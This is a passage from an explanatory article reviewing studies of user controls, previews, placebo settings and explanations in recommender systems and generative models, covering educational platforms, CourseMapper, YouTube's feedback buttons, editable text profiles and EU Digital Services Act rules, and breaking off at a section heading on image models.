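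Among the 770 students analyzed, those with the algorithm scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without AI. The benefit was 0.215 standard deviations for beginners and close to zero for students who already had some skill in Python. Students with and without the algorithm completed about the same number of problems, but those with it spent more time and made more attempts, which seems to account for most of the gain.

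The trial shows that the choice of difficulty can affect what people learn, especially if they are new to a subject. It does not show that an algorithm chooses better than a student, because no group chose its own difficulty. Beginners were also the pupils who did worse when they were free to skip exercises in Kopcha and Sullivan's study. For beginners in particular, a slider seems safer as a way to correct a good default than as a replacement for one. Ooge and colleagues designed their slider for such corrections, when pupils feel that the platform has misjudged their level.

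### How a preview could lead pupils astray

A choice can also waste time without lowering anyone's final score. Noh, Chowdhary and colleagues (2026), including Ooge and Borchers, studied this in *Simulating Learners' Task-Selection Strategies and System Constraints in Mastery Learning*. They used simulated learners and data from real pupils who had practised solving equations and interpreting graphs.

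In each run, 1,000 simulated learners chose one skill at a time, and the platform gave them a problem that involved it. They continued until the platform's estimated probability of mastery exceeded 95% for every skill. The researchers compared eight ways of choosing. Three used the kind of information a preview provides, and picked the skill with the largest expected gain, the highest expected level after practice, and the smallest possible loss, respectively. The researchers measured overpractice, which is further practice of skills the learner has already mastered.

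Learners who avoided losses averaged about 30 unnecessary practice opportunities with equations and 29 with graphs, compared with 1.7 and 3.2 for the other seven strategies. Choosing the largest expected gain was among the most efficient strategies for equations, with 1.3 unnecessary opportunities.

The way such platforms estimate mastery helps to explain this. Let *p* be the estimated probability that a pupil has mastered a skill. The simulation's default values assume that a pupil who has mastered it still makes a mistake 10% of the time, and that one who has not guesses correctly 20% of the time. After a wrong answer, the platform first lowers the estimate to

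*q* = 0.1*p* / (0.1*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*)).

It then allows for a 22% chance that a pupil who had not mastered the skill learned it from the attempt:

new *p* = *q* + 0.22(1 − *q*).

With these values, one wrong answer takes a skill from 0.80 down to 0.48, but a skill at 0.99 only drops to 0.94. A pupil who wants to avoid losses is therefore safest practising something they already know. (Very weak skills have little to lose too, but a single right answer can lift them into the range where a mistake is costly.)

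When the platform offered only skills that learners had nearly but not fully mastered, overpractice among the cautious learners fell from 30 to 1.8 for equations and from 29 to 3.2 for graphs. These limits made little difference to most of the other strategies. A platform could therefore limit the choices of cautious learners and let the others choose freely.

The simulation also casts some doubt on the shift towards nearly mastered skills that Borchers and colleagues welcomed. For equations, choosing the skills closest to mastery was the second least efficient strategy, and choosing the weakest skills was the most efficient. The gap between those two was small compared with how much avoiding losses reduced efficiency. The simulation also did not include motivation, and a real pupil who keeps failing at their weakest skill may stop practising.

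Noh and colleagues also assumed that learners never change their strategy, but a real pupil might get bored long before completing thirty unnecessary exercises. Still, four of the six pupils interviewed often tried to avoid losses, so the cautious strategy is plausible in practice. A worst-case preview would give such pupils the information they need to follow it.

Ooge and colleagues call for large randomised trials that measure learning, motivation, trust and the difficulty pupils choose. No such trial of the what-if slider appears to have been published by December 2026. A trial would have to compare the slider with and without the preview to isolate the preview's effect. It would also need separate groups that see the best case and the expected case, since pupils may choose differently depending on which they see.

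## Editing the profile, the algorithm or the list: the CourseMapper experiment

The Flemish platforms gave pupils a single slider. CourseMapper, an online course platform from the University of Duisburg-Essen in Germany, lets learners change the input, process and output of its recommender, so researchers can compare the three. Ain and colleagues, who built the recommender, randomly assigned 184 people to different sets of controls. People who could adjust their profile in detail felt more in control than people who could only sort, save and rate the recommendations. Trust, satisfaction and the other ratings hardly differed between the groups.

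### What learners could change

CourseMapper recommends YouTube videos and Wikipedia articles to people who get stuck on course slides. A learner presses a "Did Not Understand" button under a slide, sees the slide's five main concepts and marks the difficult ones. In the standard method, the platform then searches YouTube and Wikipedia for those concepts. It converts the concepts and the results into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and recommends the results closest in meaning to the concepts. Wiski estimated a pupil's ability from right and wrong answers, whereas CourseMapper relies on learners to report what they don't understand.

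Learners can refine this profile with the input controls. They can use the concepts from one slide, all slides or a list. They can also weight each concept with a slider and leave some out.

The process controls first let learners choose among four algorithms. Two compare the search results with the concepts the learner marked, and the other two with the content of the current slide. Learners can also set the weights of six factors that determine the order of the list. The default weights come from a survey in which 102 people ranked the factors by importance. By default, YouTube views (0.19) and likes (0.18) together count for about twice as much as similarity to the learner's preferences (0.17).

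The output controls let learners sort the list by similarity, date or views, save videos for later, and mark a video as helpful or not. Someone who marks a video as helpful can also say which concepts it helped with.

CourseMapper offers only a limited preview. A bar beside each ranking factor changes as the learner moves its slider, but it shows the effect on the formula, not which videos will come first. Learners who edit their concepts have to generate a new list to see what changed. This takes little effort, and one participant described playing with the sliders several times to see how the videos differed. Such trial and error works because learners can always restore the old weights.

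### Four groups, all with some control

The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and received £4.50 for about half an hour. After a demonstration video, each chose a course in nutrition, Python or basic English, marked difficult concepts and looked at the recommended videos. They then filled in a questionnaire.

All four groups, of 46 people each, could mark concepts. The basic group had no other controls, while each of the other three had one additional set, for the input, the process or the output. Nobody had two additional sets, so the experiment can't show how the sets work together.

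The setting was somewhat artificial. Most participants lived in the United Kingdom or the United States, yet 38 of the 184 chose the course in basic English. Many of those 38 probably had little trouble with the slides, so they were poorly placed to judge whether a video helped. The researchers did not measure learning or record how participants used the controls.

The table shows the average scores. The last column gives the *p*-value for an overall test of whether the four groups differed.

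| Measure | Basic | Input | Process | Output | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived control (1–5) | 3.13 | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.96 | 0.033 |
| Transparency (1–5) | 3.51 | 3.74 | 3.56 | 3.68 | 0.518 |
| Trust (1–7) | 4.84 | 4.97 | 4.89 | 4.72 | 0.965 |
| Satisfaction (1–5) | 3.61 | 3.81 | 3.65 | 3.56 | 0.547 |
| Perceived quality (1–5) | 3.64 | 3.83 | 3.64 | 3.63 | 0.659 |

Only perceived control differed significantly, and the type of control explained about 5% of the variation in its scores. The *p*-values for transparency and trust do not quite match the published averages and standard deviations, but neither difference would be significant if recalculated. The evidence for perceived control is fairly weak, because a strict correction for testing five measures would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.01.

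In pairwise comparisons, the only significant difference was between the input and output groups, with the input group scoring 0.55 points higher on perceived control (*p* = 0.030). The comparison with the basic group is more useful for a designer deciding whether to add detailed profile editing. The input group scored 0.38 points higher than the basic group, but this difference was not significant (*p* = 0.232). After adjusting for the number of comparisons, the published figures are compatible with anything from a drop of about 0.1 points to a rise of about 0.9. Detailed editing may well make people feel more in control, but the experiment was too small to establish this.

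### Why the profile may matter most

Ain and colleagues suggest that editing the profile had the strongest influence because the recommendations are based on it. CourseMapper's design supports this, since the learner's concepts determine what the platform searches for. Changing them can bring in entirely different videos, while sorting only rearranges the videos already on the list. A "helpful" rating could improve later recommendations, but participants in a single short session had little chance to notice any improvement.

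Participants' comments support this. Of the 46 people with input controls, 45 said they had a sense of control, compared with 38 in the process group, 35 in the basic group and 33 in the output group. Of the 21 people in the output group who wanted more control, 13 wanted it over the input. The process controls appealed to many people, but their four algorithms and six weighted factors are a lot to understand for someone who just wants a helpful video. One person in that group called the platform "a bit intimidating", and about half the group thought the existing options were enough.

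The researchers conclude more broadly that control over the profile is enough to create a positive impression and that other controls only strengthen it. The experiment can't test the first part, because even the basic group created its own profile by marking concepts. Testing it would require a group whose videos the platform chose without asking what they hadn't understood. In the comments, 23 people in the basic group said they felt in control because the recommendations came from concepts they had marked. That makes the claim plausible, but people can be wrong about what influenced them.

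In the input group, 34 people said that control had increased their trust, yet the group's average trust score was only 0.13 points higher than the basic group's on a seven-point scale. The question may have prompted people to look for a connection, because it asked whether controllability had influenced their trust and, if so, how.

### Feeling in control and trusting the system

Across all 184 participants, those who felt more in control also gave higher ratings for everything else. The correlations with perceived control were 0.63 for transparency, 0.61 for satisfaction, 0.57 for trust and 0.55 for perceived quality. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.)

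Ain and colleagues fitted these ratings with a statistical model in which control makes the system more transparent, transparency improves perceived quality, quality increases trust, and trust increases satisfaction. The model also allows for effects that skip steps in this chain, such as a direct effect of control on satisfaction. It accounts for 57% of the variation in trust and 69% of the variation in satisfaction.

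But the model assumes the direction of each effect. Someone who happened to get good videos might rate the whole system more favourably, including how much control it offered. All the ratings also came from one questionnaire, so people who tend to give high ratings would produce correlations between the qualities even if none affected another.

Random assignment to groups allows a rough check of the researchers' explanation. If the entire correlation between perceived control and trust came from control increasing trust, the 0.55-point gap in perceived control between the input and output groups should produce a gap in trust of about 0.4 points. The actual gap was 0.25 points, with a margin of error of more than 0.5, so the data fit both the researchers' explanation and no effect on trust. In the Flemish trial, which had even fewer participants in each group, the slider alone did not significantly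 increase trust either.

### The smaller study that came first

Ain, Chatti and colleagues had previously tested the same kinds of controls with 30 students in *Designing and Evaluating an Educational Recommender System*, and the results looked much more positive. Average ratings ranged from 3.86 to 4.45 out of 5, with 4.16 for perceived control and 4.2 for transparency. Twenty-seven students considered the recommender transparent.

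The researchers concluded that control increases transparency, trust and satisfaction. But every student used all three kinds of control, so the study had nothing to compare their ratings with. Some students may also have given generous ratings out of politeness, since they came from the researchers' own current and past courses and each worked through the tasks in a video call that took 90 minutes on average.

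Students in the first study were also asked a different question about control, namely whether they felt in control of modifying their interest profile, while the second study included a statement about having limited control over how CourseMapper made recommendations. A person can find a profile easy to edit and still feel they have little say in what the system does with it. This could help explain why even the input group in the larger study averaged only 3.51.

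The first study found only a fairly weak relationship between transparency and trust, and the researchers suggested that too many controls might overwhelm people and so limit their trust. In the larger study, however, the correlation between transparency and trust was 0.63, the same as between perceived control and transparency. The first study had only 30 participants, too few to estimate correlations precisely, so its weaker result may have been due to chance.

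### Earlier experiments with editable profiles

CourseMapper's sliders have predecessors in music and film recommenders. *TasteWeights* (Bostandjiev, O'Donovan and Höllerer, 2012) combined predictions from sources such as Wikipedia, Facebook and Twitter to recommend music. Users could filter the results and move sliders to change the weights of their interests and of the sources. Bostandjiev and colleagues compared interactive and non-interactive ways of combining the sources, and found that explanation and interaction through the visual display increased both satisfaction and the relevance of the recommendations. Because the display both explained the system and let people control it, this result does not show how much each contributed.

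In *Inspectability and Control in Social Recommenders*, Knijnenburg, O'Donovan and colleagues (2012) studied inspectability and control separately in an experiment with 267 people. Inspectability means that users can see how the system arrives at its recommendations, which here were based on the musical tastes of their Facebook friends. According to slides on the experiment by Bostandjiev, Knijnenburg and colleagues, participants needed at least five music "likes" and some overlap in taste with at least five friends. Lists were limited to ten recommendations to avoid overloading people. Ain and colleagues report that control made the recommender easier to understand, which in turn improved people's opinion of its recommendations.

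Schaffer, Höllerer and O'Donovan (2015) came closest to a preview in *Hypothetical Recommendation*, where people could add, delete and re-rate films in their profile and immediately see the resulting recommendations. This feedback helped people find and remove the items that were causing poor recommendations, which is the practical benefit a what-if explanation should have. Updating the profile also increased trust, whether or not the recommendations had become more accurate. A rise in trust is therefore poor evidence that an editable profile has improved the recommendations.

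People can also feel more in control of a system without being more satisfied with it. *Out of control?* reports an experiment with 248 users of a news recommender. Those with explicit settings felt more in control, but they were no more satisfied and seldom used the settings. Some people may value the option to intervene even if they rarely need it.

### Information that people cannot act on

The Flemish trial suggested that a slider needs some display of its impact. Information about a recommender may also need a control to go with it. In an experiment with 161 people, transparency alone was not enough to give participants a sense of agency, the feeling that they could understand and influence the system. It could even leave them feeling less empowered than people who saw only the recommendations. Transparency together with control significantly increased their sense of agency, especially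 if they could influence the results directly.

An early plan for this experiment used a mock news recommender. A notice told participants what data the system would collect. Some could refuse to share the data, and some could choose what proportion of the news the system would tailor to them. Under the plan, everyone would see the same 12 headlines at the end, regardless of their choices, so that differences in the news would not affect their ratings. This makes the setting a placebo control, which appears to work but has no effect on the output. The only visible difference would be a note telling people who had refused to share their data that their headlines were randomly selected. If the final experiment kept this feature, the participants' greater sense of agency can't have come from a change in the news and may have come simply from having a choice.

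*Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a mock-up of TikTok that connects information about the feed with control over it. Users had sliders for five kinds of data, including search history, demographics and friends' activities, and an icon on each video showed which kind had contributed most to its recommendation. A user who gave more weight to their own likes and viewing habits could check whether more videos had the matching green icon. A diary also linked actions, such as following a creator or skipping a video, to later changes in the feed.

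In interviews, 19 participants said that these features helped them understand how their actions influenced the feed. But they were using a clickable mock-up without a working recommender, so the study could not test whether their understanding was correct. The icons and the diary also show an effect only after the user has acted, so a person deciding whether to follow a creator would still have to guess how that would change the feed.

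### Learner models that pupils can question

In education, the profile often contains more sensitive information than musical taste, such as an estimate of ability. Researchers call a learner model open if learners can see it, as some pupils could in Wiski's chart. Opening the model can help learners reflect on their knowledge and notice mistakes. Learners could view but not change the open learner models that Ain and colleagues found in other educational recommenders.

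Several options fall between viewing and unrestricted editing. Learners could suggest a change and let the system decide, or they could back up their suggestion by answering test questions. Mabbott and Bull (2006) studied such options in *Student Preferences for Editing, Persuading, and Negotiating the Open Learner Model* and found that learners were less comfortable with full editing than with making suggestions.

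The apparent conflict with the CourseMapper results, where people with the most control over their profile felt most in control, may arise because the two profiles contain different kinds of information. A learner usually knows which concepts on a slide are confusing, and a mistake there leads only to an unnecessary video. A mastery level is an estimate of ability, and learners may reasonably doubt that they can estimate it better than the software. Changing the level could also give them unsuitable exercises for some time, as with Wiski's slider.

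Comfort and perceived control are also different measures. A learner who can overwrite a mastery level has a great deal of control but is also responsible for getting the level right. A preview could reduce that burden by showing which exercises would follow from the new level, though it would not show whether the level was accurate.

### A chatbot's memory as a profile

Many chatbots also keep a user model, as a saved memory. It can consist of short sentences, such as "The user is vegetarian", which the program adds to the language model's input. When OpenAI launched saved memories for ChatGPT in 2024, users could open the list, delete individual entries and ask the chatbot to remember or forget something. In 2025, the company also let ChatGPT draw on past conversations, without listing all the information it used from them. Neither version showed users in advance how a particular entry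 would change later answers.

Sentences like these are easier to understand than a rating of 1548 or six ranking weights. Most also describe facts and preferences that the user knows better than the system, so the reactions of Mabbott and Bull's learners are probably a poor guide to how people feel about editing such sentences. An entry such as "The user is a beginner at statistics" is an exception because it estimates an ability the user may misjudge.

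A memory entry's effect is harder to predict than its meaning. A CourseMapper learner who removes a concept can generate a new list and see the difference, but a memory entry applies to every later conversation, including ones the user has not thought of. Someone might save "The user is a nurse" to get more technical answers about medicine, and then find hospitals mentioned in a birthday poem. The entry has no weight that the user could lower for poems, but they could make the wording more specific.

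A product could preview the entry's effect by answering a sample question with and without it. Because language models sample their answers, a single pair could mislead. Suppose a user asks for a dinner menu for guests, and the model suggests an entirely vegetarian menu 30% of the time without the entry and 90% of the time with it. A preview showing one answer without the entry and one with it would show a change from a menu with meat to a vegetarian one in 63% of cases (0.7 × 0.9). In another 34%, both menus would be of the same type, and the entry would seem to have no effect. In the remaining 3%, the entry would seem to have added meat.

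Showing ten menus of each kind would make the difference much clearer, but the system would have to generate ten times as many. The user would still see the effect only on dinner menus, and would have to think of other requests the entry might affect.

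## Feed controls that please users without changing much

People can be satisfied with a control that doesn't do what its label says. In *The illusion of control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) showed this using an experimental social media feed with settings whose effects users would find hard to check. One setting, a slider for the popularity of posts, worked for some people and rearranged the feed at random for others. People were more satisfied with their feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked.

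Users also often blamed themselves when the posts did not match what they had asked for, with both the working controls and the random ones. A designer would therefore learn very little about whether the slider works by surveying such users.

Moving a random slider changes the feed, though in a way unrelated to popularity, so the slider is not strictly a placebo control. This detail mattered when a later team, which included Vaccaro, tested the slider again.

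### A larger experiment with a smaller effect

In the main experiment of *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025), 762 American adults chose topics such as sports or news and browsed matching Twitter posts for 60 seconds. Each of the working slider's seven positions showed posts from one band of popularity, measured by likes. The placebo slider shuffled the posts, divided them into seven equal groups and showed one group at each position.

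The researchers randomly assigned people to five versions of the feed:

| Version of the feed | People | Share who used the control |
|---|---|---|
| No control, newest posts first | 66 | – |
| No control, random order | 66 | – |
| Working slider | 254 | 32% |
| Placebo slider | 226 | 28% |
| Button that swaps the first two threads | 150 | 29% |

The random feed was included because people might enjoy shuffled posts simply for their variety. The swap button tested whether people like clicking on things and seeing them move.

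Satisfaction hardly differed between the versions. The largest estimated gap, between the working slider and the random feed without a control, was 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. In the 2018 study, the placebo slider had raised satisfaction by about one point.

Low use explains part of the difference. If 30% of people use a slider and it makes them one point happier, the group's average rises by only 0.3 points. But Hsu and colleagues also ran follow-up experiments and combined the results for 123 people who browsed their own Twitter feeds. More than 60% of those with a slider used it, so a one-point benefit for them should have raised the average by over 0.6 points. The estimated average was no higher with a working slider than with no control, and a gain of more than 0.43 points was unlikely according to the analysis.

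The researchers suggest another reason for the larger effect in 2018. The original feed showed only ten posts at a time, so moving even the random slider gave people something new to read. In the later experiments, people could keep scrolling. Some of the original "placebo effect" may therefore have been a real benefit not described on the label.

A small effect did remain among people who used a slider, whether or not it worked. In the main experiment, using the placebo slider raised the estimated probability of feeling in control from 8% to 12%, and people who felt more in control were more satisfied. Neither the swap button nor the random order made a practical difference. Hsu and colleagues conclude that people's expectations of the slider best explain the effect. But they did not measure expectations, and participants chose whether to use the slider, so those who did may have differed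 from the others in ways the analysis missed.

Research on choice in general also gives reason to doubt that people are easily fooled. Across 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) found that having a choice rarely made people think a good outcome was more likely, unless the choice actually made it more likely. People can still enjoy a choice they know makes no difference, so this result does not rule out an effect on satisfaction.

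### What a placebo group can show

Most studies of controls compare people who have the control with people who don't. Suppose a study adds a third group with a placebo slider, and average satisfaction is 4.0 with no slider, 4.6 with the placebo and 4.7 with the working slider. Then 0.6 of the 0.7-point gain came from having a slider to move, and only 0.1 from what the slider does. Without the placebo group, the designers would probably credit the slider's function with all 0.7 points.

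This subtraction is valid only if users expect as much from the placebo as from the real control. *The Pervasive Problem With Placebos in Psychology* likewise argues that researchers can attribute an improvement to a psychological treatment only if the comparison group expected to improve just as much. A slider that looks broken would be a poor placebo, and so would one that accidentally improves the feed, which is why Hsu and colleagues also needed a random feed without a slider.

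If a study measures only satisfaction, even a perfect placebo group may not show whether a control works. When users rate a real slider and a fake one equally, the real one may do nothing, or it may work without people noticing or caring. To find out which, researchers have to measure the output or what people can do with it.

### Explanations that contain no reasons

Explanations can be placebos too. Ooge and colleagues tested a placebo explanation on Wiski, the Flemish maths website, before it had a difficulty slider. Thirty-seven pupils aged 13 to 18 solved five exercises and received three recommendations after each. Twelve saw a real explanation, which stated that the exercise matched their level, estimated how many attempts they would need and showed how many their peers had needed. Another 12 saw the placebo, which gave the algorithm's calculation as the only reason for the recommendation.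 The remaining 13 saw no explanation.

The real explanation increased trust compared with no explanation (*p* = 0.014) and with the placebo (*p* = 0.013) when the researchers averaged several aspects of trust, including perceived transparency. Answers to a single question about trust showed no such increase. Pupils with the placebo tended to give higher ratings on that question than those with the real explanation, although groups of 12 are too small to draw a firm conclusion from this difference.

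None of the ratings differed significantly between the placebo explanation and no explanation. Some pupils saw through the placebo, but one wrote that Wiski's algorithm recommended the exercise, "thus I trust the algorithm". Two pupils who had seen no explanation seemed to believe they had received one.

The pupils' behaviour did not match their ratings. Those without an explanation accepted fewer recommendations than those with the real one (*p* = 0.007), which the researchers take as further evidence that real explanations increase trust. But they also accepted fewer than pupils with the placebo (*p* = 0.039), so an empty sentence may have been enough to make pupils follow the recommendations. The evidence is weak, because the difference would probably not be significant in a two-sided test.

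Ooge and colleagues could not tell whether the real explanation helped pupils choose better exercises. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, used a task with correct answers, so they could measure what people had learned. They asked 189 people at what age fictional Americans should start drawing their Social Security pension to get the most money in total. Starting later brings higher monthly payments but fewer of them, and married couples face further rules.

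Participants first practised on ten cases and saw the correct filing age after each one. One group got no explanation. A second got placebo explanations, such as that filing at 70 would bring this person the most benefits in the long run. A third got what the researchers call actionable explanations, which gave a reason that people could apply to other cases, such as that someone with a long lifespan should file later to increase their monthly payments. Everyone then solved ten new cases without help.

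| Explanation during practice | Average error in the test (years) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.87 |
| Placebo | 3.05 |
| Actionable | 2.52 |

People who had read the actionable explanations made significantly smaller errors than those who had read the placebos (*p* = 0.0025), but the two groups' satisfaction with the AI agent that explained the answers was equivalent to within half a point on a seven-point scale. A company that surveyed only its users' satisfaction would therefore have had no reason to prefer the actionable explanations.

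Satisfaction with the agent had almost no correlation with people's errors (−0.07), but those who said the explanations had helped them tended to make smaller errors (−0.32). People who found the task easy may have given the explanations some of the credit. Average answers to the helpfulness question also did not differ significantly between the placebo and actionable groups.

The placebo group was essential because people who saw no explanations could not rate them. Without it, the study could have shown how much people liked the actionable explanations, but not that they liked empty ones just as much. The difference in errors would also have been less convincing, because the actionable group's advantage over the group without explanations was not quite significant (*p* = 0.073). Its advantage in the bonuses participants earned for accurate answers was significant (*p* = 0.036).

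### What YouTube's buttons did

Outsiders can't see how a control affects a commercial platform's ranking formula, but they can observe what happens after people use the control. Ricks and McCrosky (2022) did this for YouTube in *Does This Button Work?*, a study for Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. With 22,722 volunteers, they tested four ways to reject a recommendation: pressing "Dislike", "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel", or removing a video from the watch history.

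Volunteers installed a browser extension that put a "Stop recommending" button on YouTube's videos. The button looked the same to everyone, but the extension sent YouTube different signals for different groups of volunteers. For one group it sent nothing, which made the button a placebo. The researchers then measured how often YouTube recommended videos similar to those the volunteers had rejected, partly by using a machine-learning model to judge similarity.

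The placebo group serves a different purpose in this audit. People who reject a video may be losing interest in the subject and watching less of it anyway, so similar recommendations could become rarer even if YouTube ignored the button. Comparing them with people who also pressed a button, but whose rejections never reached YouTube, removes this effect.

The Independent's *YouTube's 'dislike' button has minimal impact on algorithm, researchers say* reports results from more than 567 million recommendations. "Don't recommend channel" reduced unwanted recommendations by 43%, removing a video from the watch history by 29%, "Dislike" by 12% and "Not interested" by 11%.

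The audit also counted similar videos from other channels, so the figure for "Don't recommend channel" does not mean that a blocked channel came back 57% of the time. YouTube objected that its controls are not designed to remove entire topics or viewpoints. That is a reasonable argument against a target of 100%, since a person who rejects one cookery video may still want others. It is a less convincing defence of "Not interested", which many people would expect to reduce similar recommendations by more than a tenth.

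Unlike the users of the placebo slider in 2018, many volunteers were unhappy with the controls. According to DataEthics.eu's *Investigation shows that YouTube’s user controls are ineffective*, 39.3% of those surveyed felt that the controls had no impact on their recommendations. The audit did find effects, but they were hard to notice. For someone who gets 20 unwanted recommendations in an average month, a 12% reduction brings the count down to about 18, while chance alone could easily move it by four or five. Nobody could detect such an effect from their own feed, though it shows up clearly across thousands of people.

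The audit therefore found what a satisfaction survey could not, and did so without access to YouTube's code. But the figures are for 2022, and YouTube's recommender may respond differently now.

### Forecasts that people can adjust slightly

A control that changes very little can still be useful. In experiments published in 2018 as *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to predict school students' percentiles (the share of students who had scored lower) on a standardised maths test. Participants could earn more by being accurate, and they had to choose between their own forecasts and those of a statistical model they knew to be imperfect.

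Only about a third of people chose to use the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with about three quarters when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. In a second experiment, people were about as willing to use the model when they could move its forecasts by only 2 percentiles as when they could move them by 10. People who could make adjustments were also more satisfied with the process.

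They also made better forecasts, mostly because being able to adjust the model made them more likely to use it, and it was more accurate than they were. The adjustments themselves could help only a little, since changing a forecast by 2 percentiles can improve it by at most 2 percentiles.

This result would be harder to apply to a news feed. The researchers knew their model was better than most participants' judgement because they had the students' actual scores. A feed has no correct order to compare with, and a platform may rank posts partly to keep people watching. Giving users a little control could therefore make them accept a bad algorithm as well as a good one.

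### Feeds that people can steer in ordinary language

Since late 2025, some platforms have let people describe what they want in their own words. Instagram introduced "Your Algorithm" in December 2025 for Reels, its short videos. It lists topics inferred from a user's activity and lets the user type in others they want to see more or less of. Threads, also owned by Meta, followed in February 2026 with "Dear Algo". A user writes a public post that begins with those words and describes what they want to see, and the request affects their feed for three days. Spotify has a similar feature that turns a written description into a playlist.

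These controls are more precise than a "Not interested" button, because a user can say whether they are tired of one comedian or of comedy in general. They are also harder to check, because a person who asks for more gardening posts will probably notice any that appear but is unlikely to know how many would have appeared anyway.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent audit of the effects of "Your Algorithm" or "Dear Algo". Mozilla's method would suit them fairly well. An extension could pass on some people's requests, withhold others and count the posts on the requested topic in both groups. "Dear Algo" requests are public posts, which are hard to withhold without the user noticing, so that audit would need a different comparison, perhaps between paired accounts that behave identically except for the request.

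### How an editable text profile works

Researchers can test such controls more thoroughly in systems they build themselves. Öncel, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations*, describe a recommender that represents each user with a paragraph of text, which the user can read and edit. They tested it with films, music and clothing. For films, it works as follows:

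1. An AI model watches each film's trailer and writes a short description. The researchers withhold the film's title so that the model can't draw on what it already knows about the film.
2. A language model reads the descriptions of the films a user has liked and summarises the person's taste. This summary is the editable profile.
3. A text encoder converts the profile into 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning. The researchers first train it to predict the mix of genres in the user's history, so that words about genres have a strong influence on the result.
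4. They then train the system to match these numbers with the representation of the same user in an ordinary collaborative-filtering recommender, and to keep them apart from those of other users.
5. The final component uses the result to score every film in the catalogue, and the system recommends the 20 with the highest scores.

If the user edits the profile, the system only has to repeat the conversion, which takes about 20 milliseconds, and the scoring, which takes less than one millisecond. This is fast enough to update the list as the user types. The slow step, in which the language model writes a new profile from scratch, takes 10 to 13 seconds but happens in advance. The preview depends on a scoring step much like the one in a conventional recommender.

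To check whether edits have the intended effect, the researchers had another language model remove every reference to a genre from a profile, or add one mention of a missing genre. They then measured the change in that genre's share of the top 20 recommendations. If a user's list had six horror films before the edit and two after, the change would be −0.2. If the control works, removals should produce negative changes and additions should produce positive ones.

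Removing a genre from the profile clearly reduced its share of the recommendations. Adding one worked well for some genres and less well for others. Drama was relatively hard to add or remove, partly because about half of the 11,355 films have that label. Many films have several labels, and about 1,200 of the romances are also dramas, so a user who asks for more romance is likely to get more drama too. The test measured only the targeted genre, so it does not show how much the rest of the list changed.

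A further test shows how a text box can mislead people. The researchers rewrote profiles to state that the user disliked a genre, for example by changing "enjoys horror" to "dislikes horror". The standard version, which had learned only from descriptions of what people liked, did not consistently recommend less of that genre. A version trained on both likes and dislikes did. Both versions accept the sentence, so users could not tell from the text box which one they have. In the standard version, writing "dislikes horror" could have little effect on how much horror a person is shown, although deleting the word "horror" from the same profile would work.

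The editable profile also makes the recommendations less accurate. Öncel and colleagues added it to seven existing recommenders and compared them with the originals on a standard measure of how well a system ranks relevant items near the top. Scores fell by about 3% to 6% for films, 3% to 18% for clothing and 9% to 32% for music. The researchers call the drop modest, which is fair for films but hard to accept for music, where a short paragraph evidently leaves out a lot about a person's taste.

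A language model made all the edits in these tests, so the tests show that the system responds to well-written changes, but not that ordinary users would know what to write. Users could learn by trial and error, since the list updates almost immediately, but Vaccaro's participants also saw their feed change and found reasons to believe that a random slider worked. A display that counts the horror films before and after an edit would make it harder for users to misjudge whether the edit worked.

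### What EU law requires

Regulators have punished misleading settings before. Hsu and colleagues cite a Facebook option that appeared to restrict data to a user's friends, while the company still shared it with outside apps those friends used. A lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement followed.

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except those of small companies, to describe the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language in their terms and conditions. The description must include the most significant criteria, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options that let users change or influence the parameters. If a platform offers several options for ordering its content, users must be able to choose and change their preferred one at any time, using a control that is easy to reach from the part of the interface where the ordered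 content appears.

Article 38 also requires the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling for each of their recommenders. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things such as a person's interests. A feed that shows the newest posts first could meet this requirement.

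Neither article requires a preview or sets a minimum effect for a control. A platform could describe a "Not interested" button accurately in its terms, put it beside every video and comply with Article 27 even if the button reduced similar recommendations by only 11%. A button that did nothing would be riskier, because Article 25 prohibits interfaces that deceive users.

The option without profiling that Article 38 requires is easier to audit than a feedback button, because the rule concerns which data the system uses. An auditor could create two accounts in the same place that follow the same people, give them very different viewing histories and switch both to that option. If the feeds still reflected those histories, the option would not comply with the law.

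## Can people reach an output they know the model can produce?

Öncel and colleagues' tests did not show whether ordinary users can find the right words to steer a recommender. The question matters even more for generative models. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) showed people a model's output and asked them to make the same model produce it again. Raters judged most of the attempts unsatisfactory.

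The researchers measured *steerability*, which is how well a person with a specific goal can get a model to produce an output that meets it.

### Two reasons for a poor result

Suppose someone needs an illustration for a talk and could score every conceivable image by how well it suits the purpose. The best conceivable image scores 10, the best one the model can produce scores 9, and the person ends up with a 5. The shortfall then has two parts:

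10 − 5 = (10 − 9) + (9 − 5)

The first part (1 point) is the *producibility gap*, the difference between the ideal and the best output the model can produce. The second (4 points) is the *steerability gap*, the difference between that best output and what the person gets from the model.

A better model can close the first gap without helping the person. If an upgrade raised the model's best image to a 10 and the person still got a 5, the steerability gap would grow from 4 points to 5. The upgraded model would still score higher on benchmarks that rate only how realistic or varied its images are.

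When someone fails to get the output they want in ordinary use, it is hard to tell whether their prompts were poor or the model was unable to produce it. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to replicate images from stock-picture websites with OpenAI's image models DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3. Failures in that task could have had either cause.

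Vafa and colleagues avoid this problem by using an output the model has already produced as the goal. The producibility gap is therefore zero, and any remaining distance from the goal is the steerability gap.

This reproduction test is stricter than most real tasks. Someone preparing a talk, for example, would be happy with many different images. But the test is also easier in one way, because participants can look at the goal the whole time, whereas users often begin with only a vague idea of what they want.

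### Ten image models

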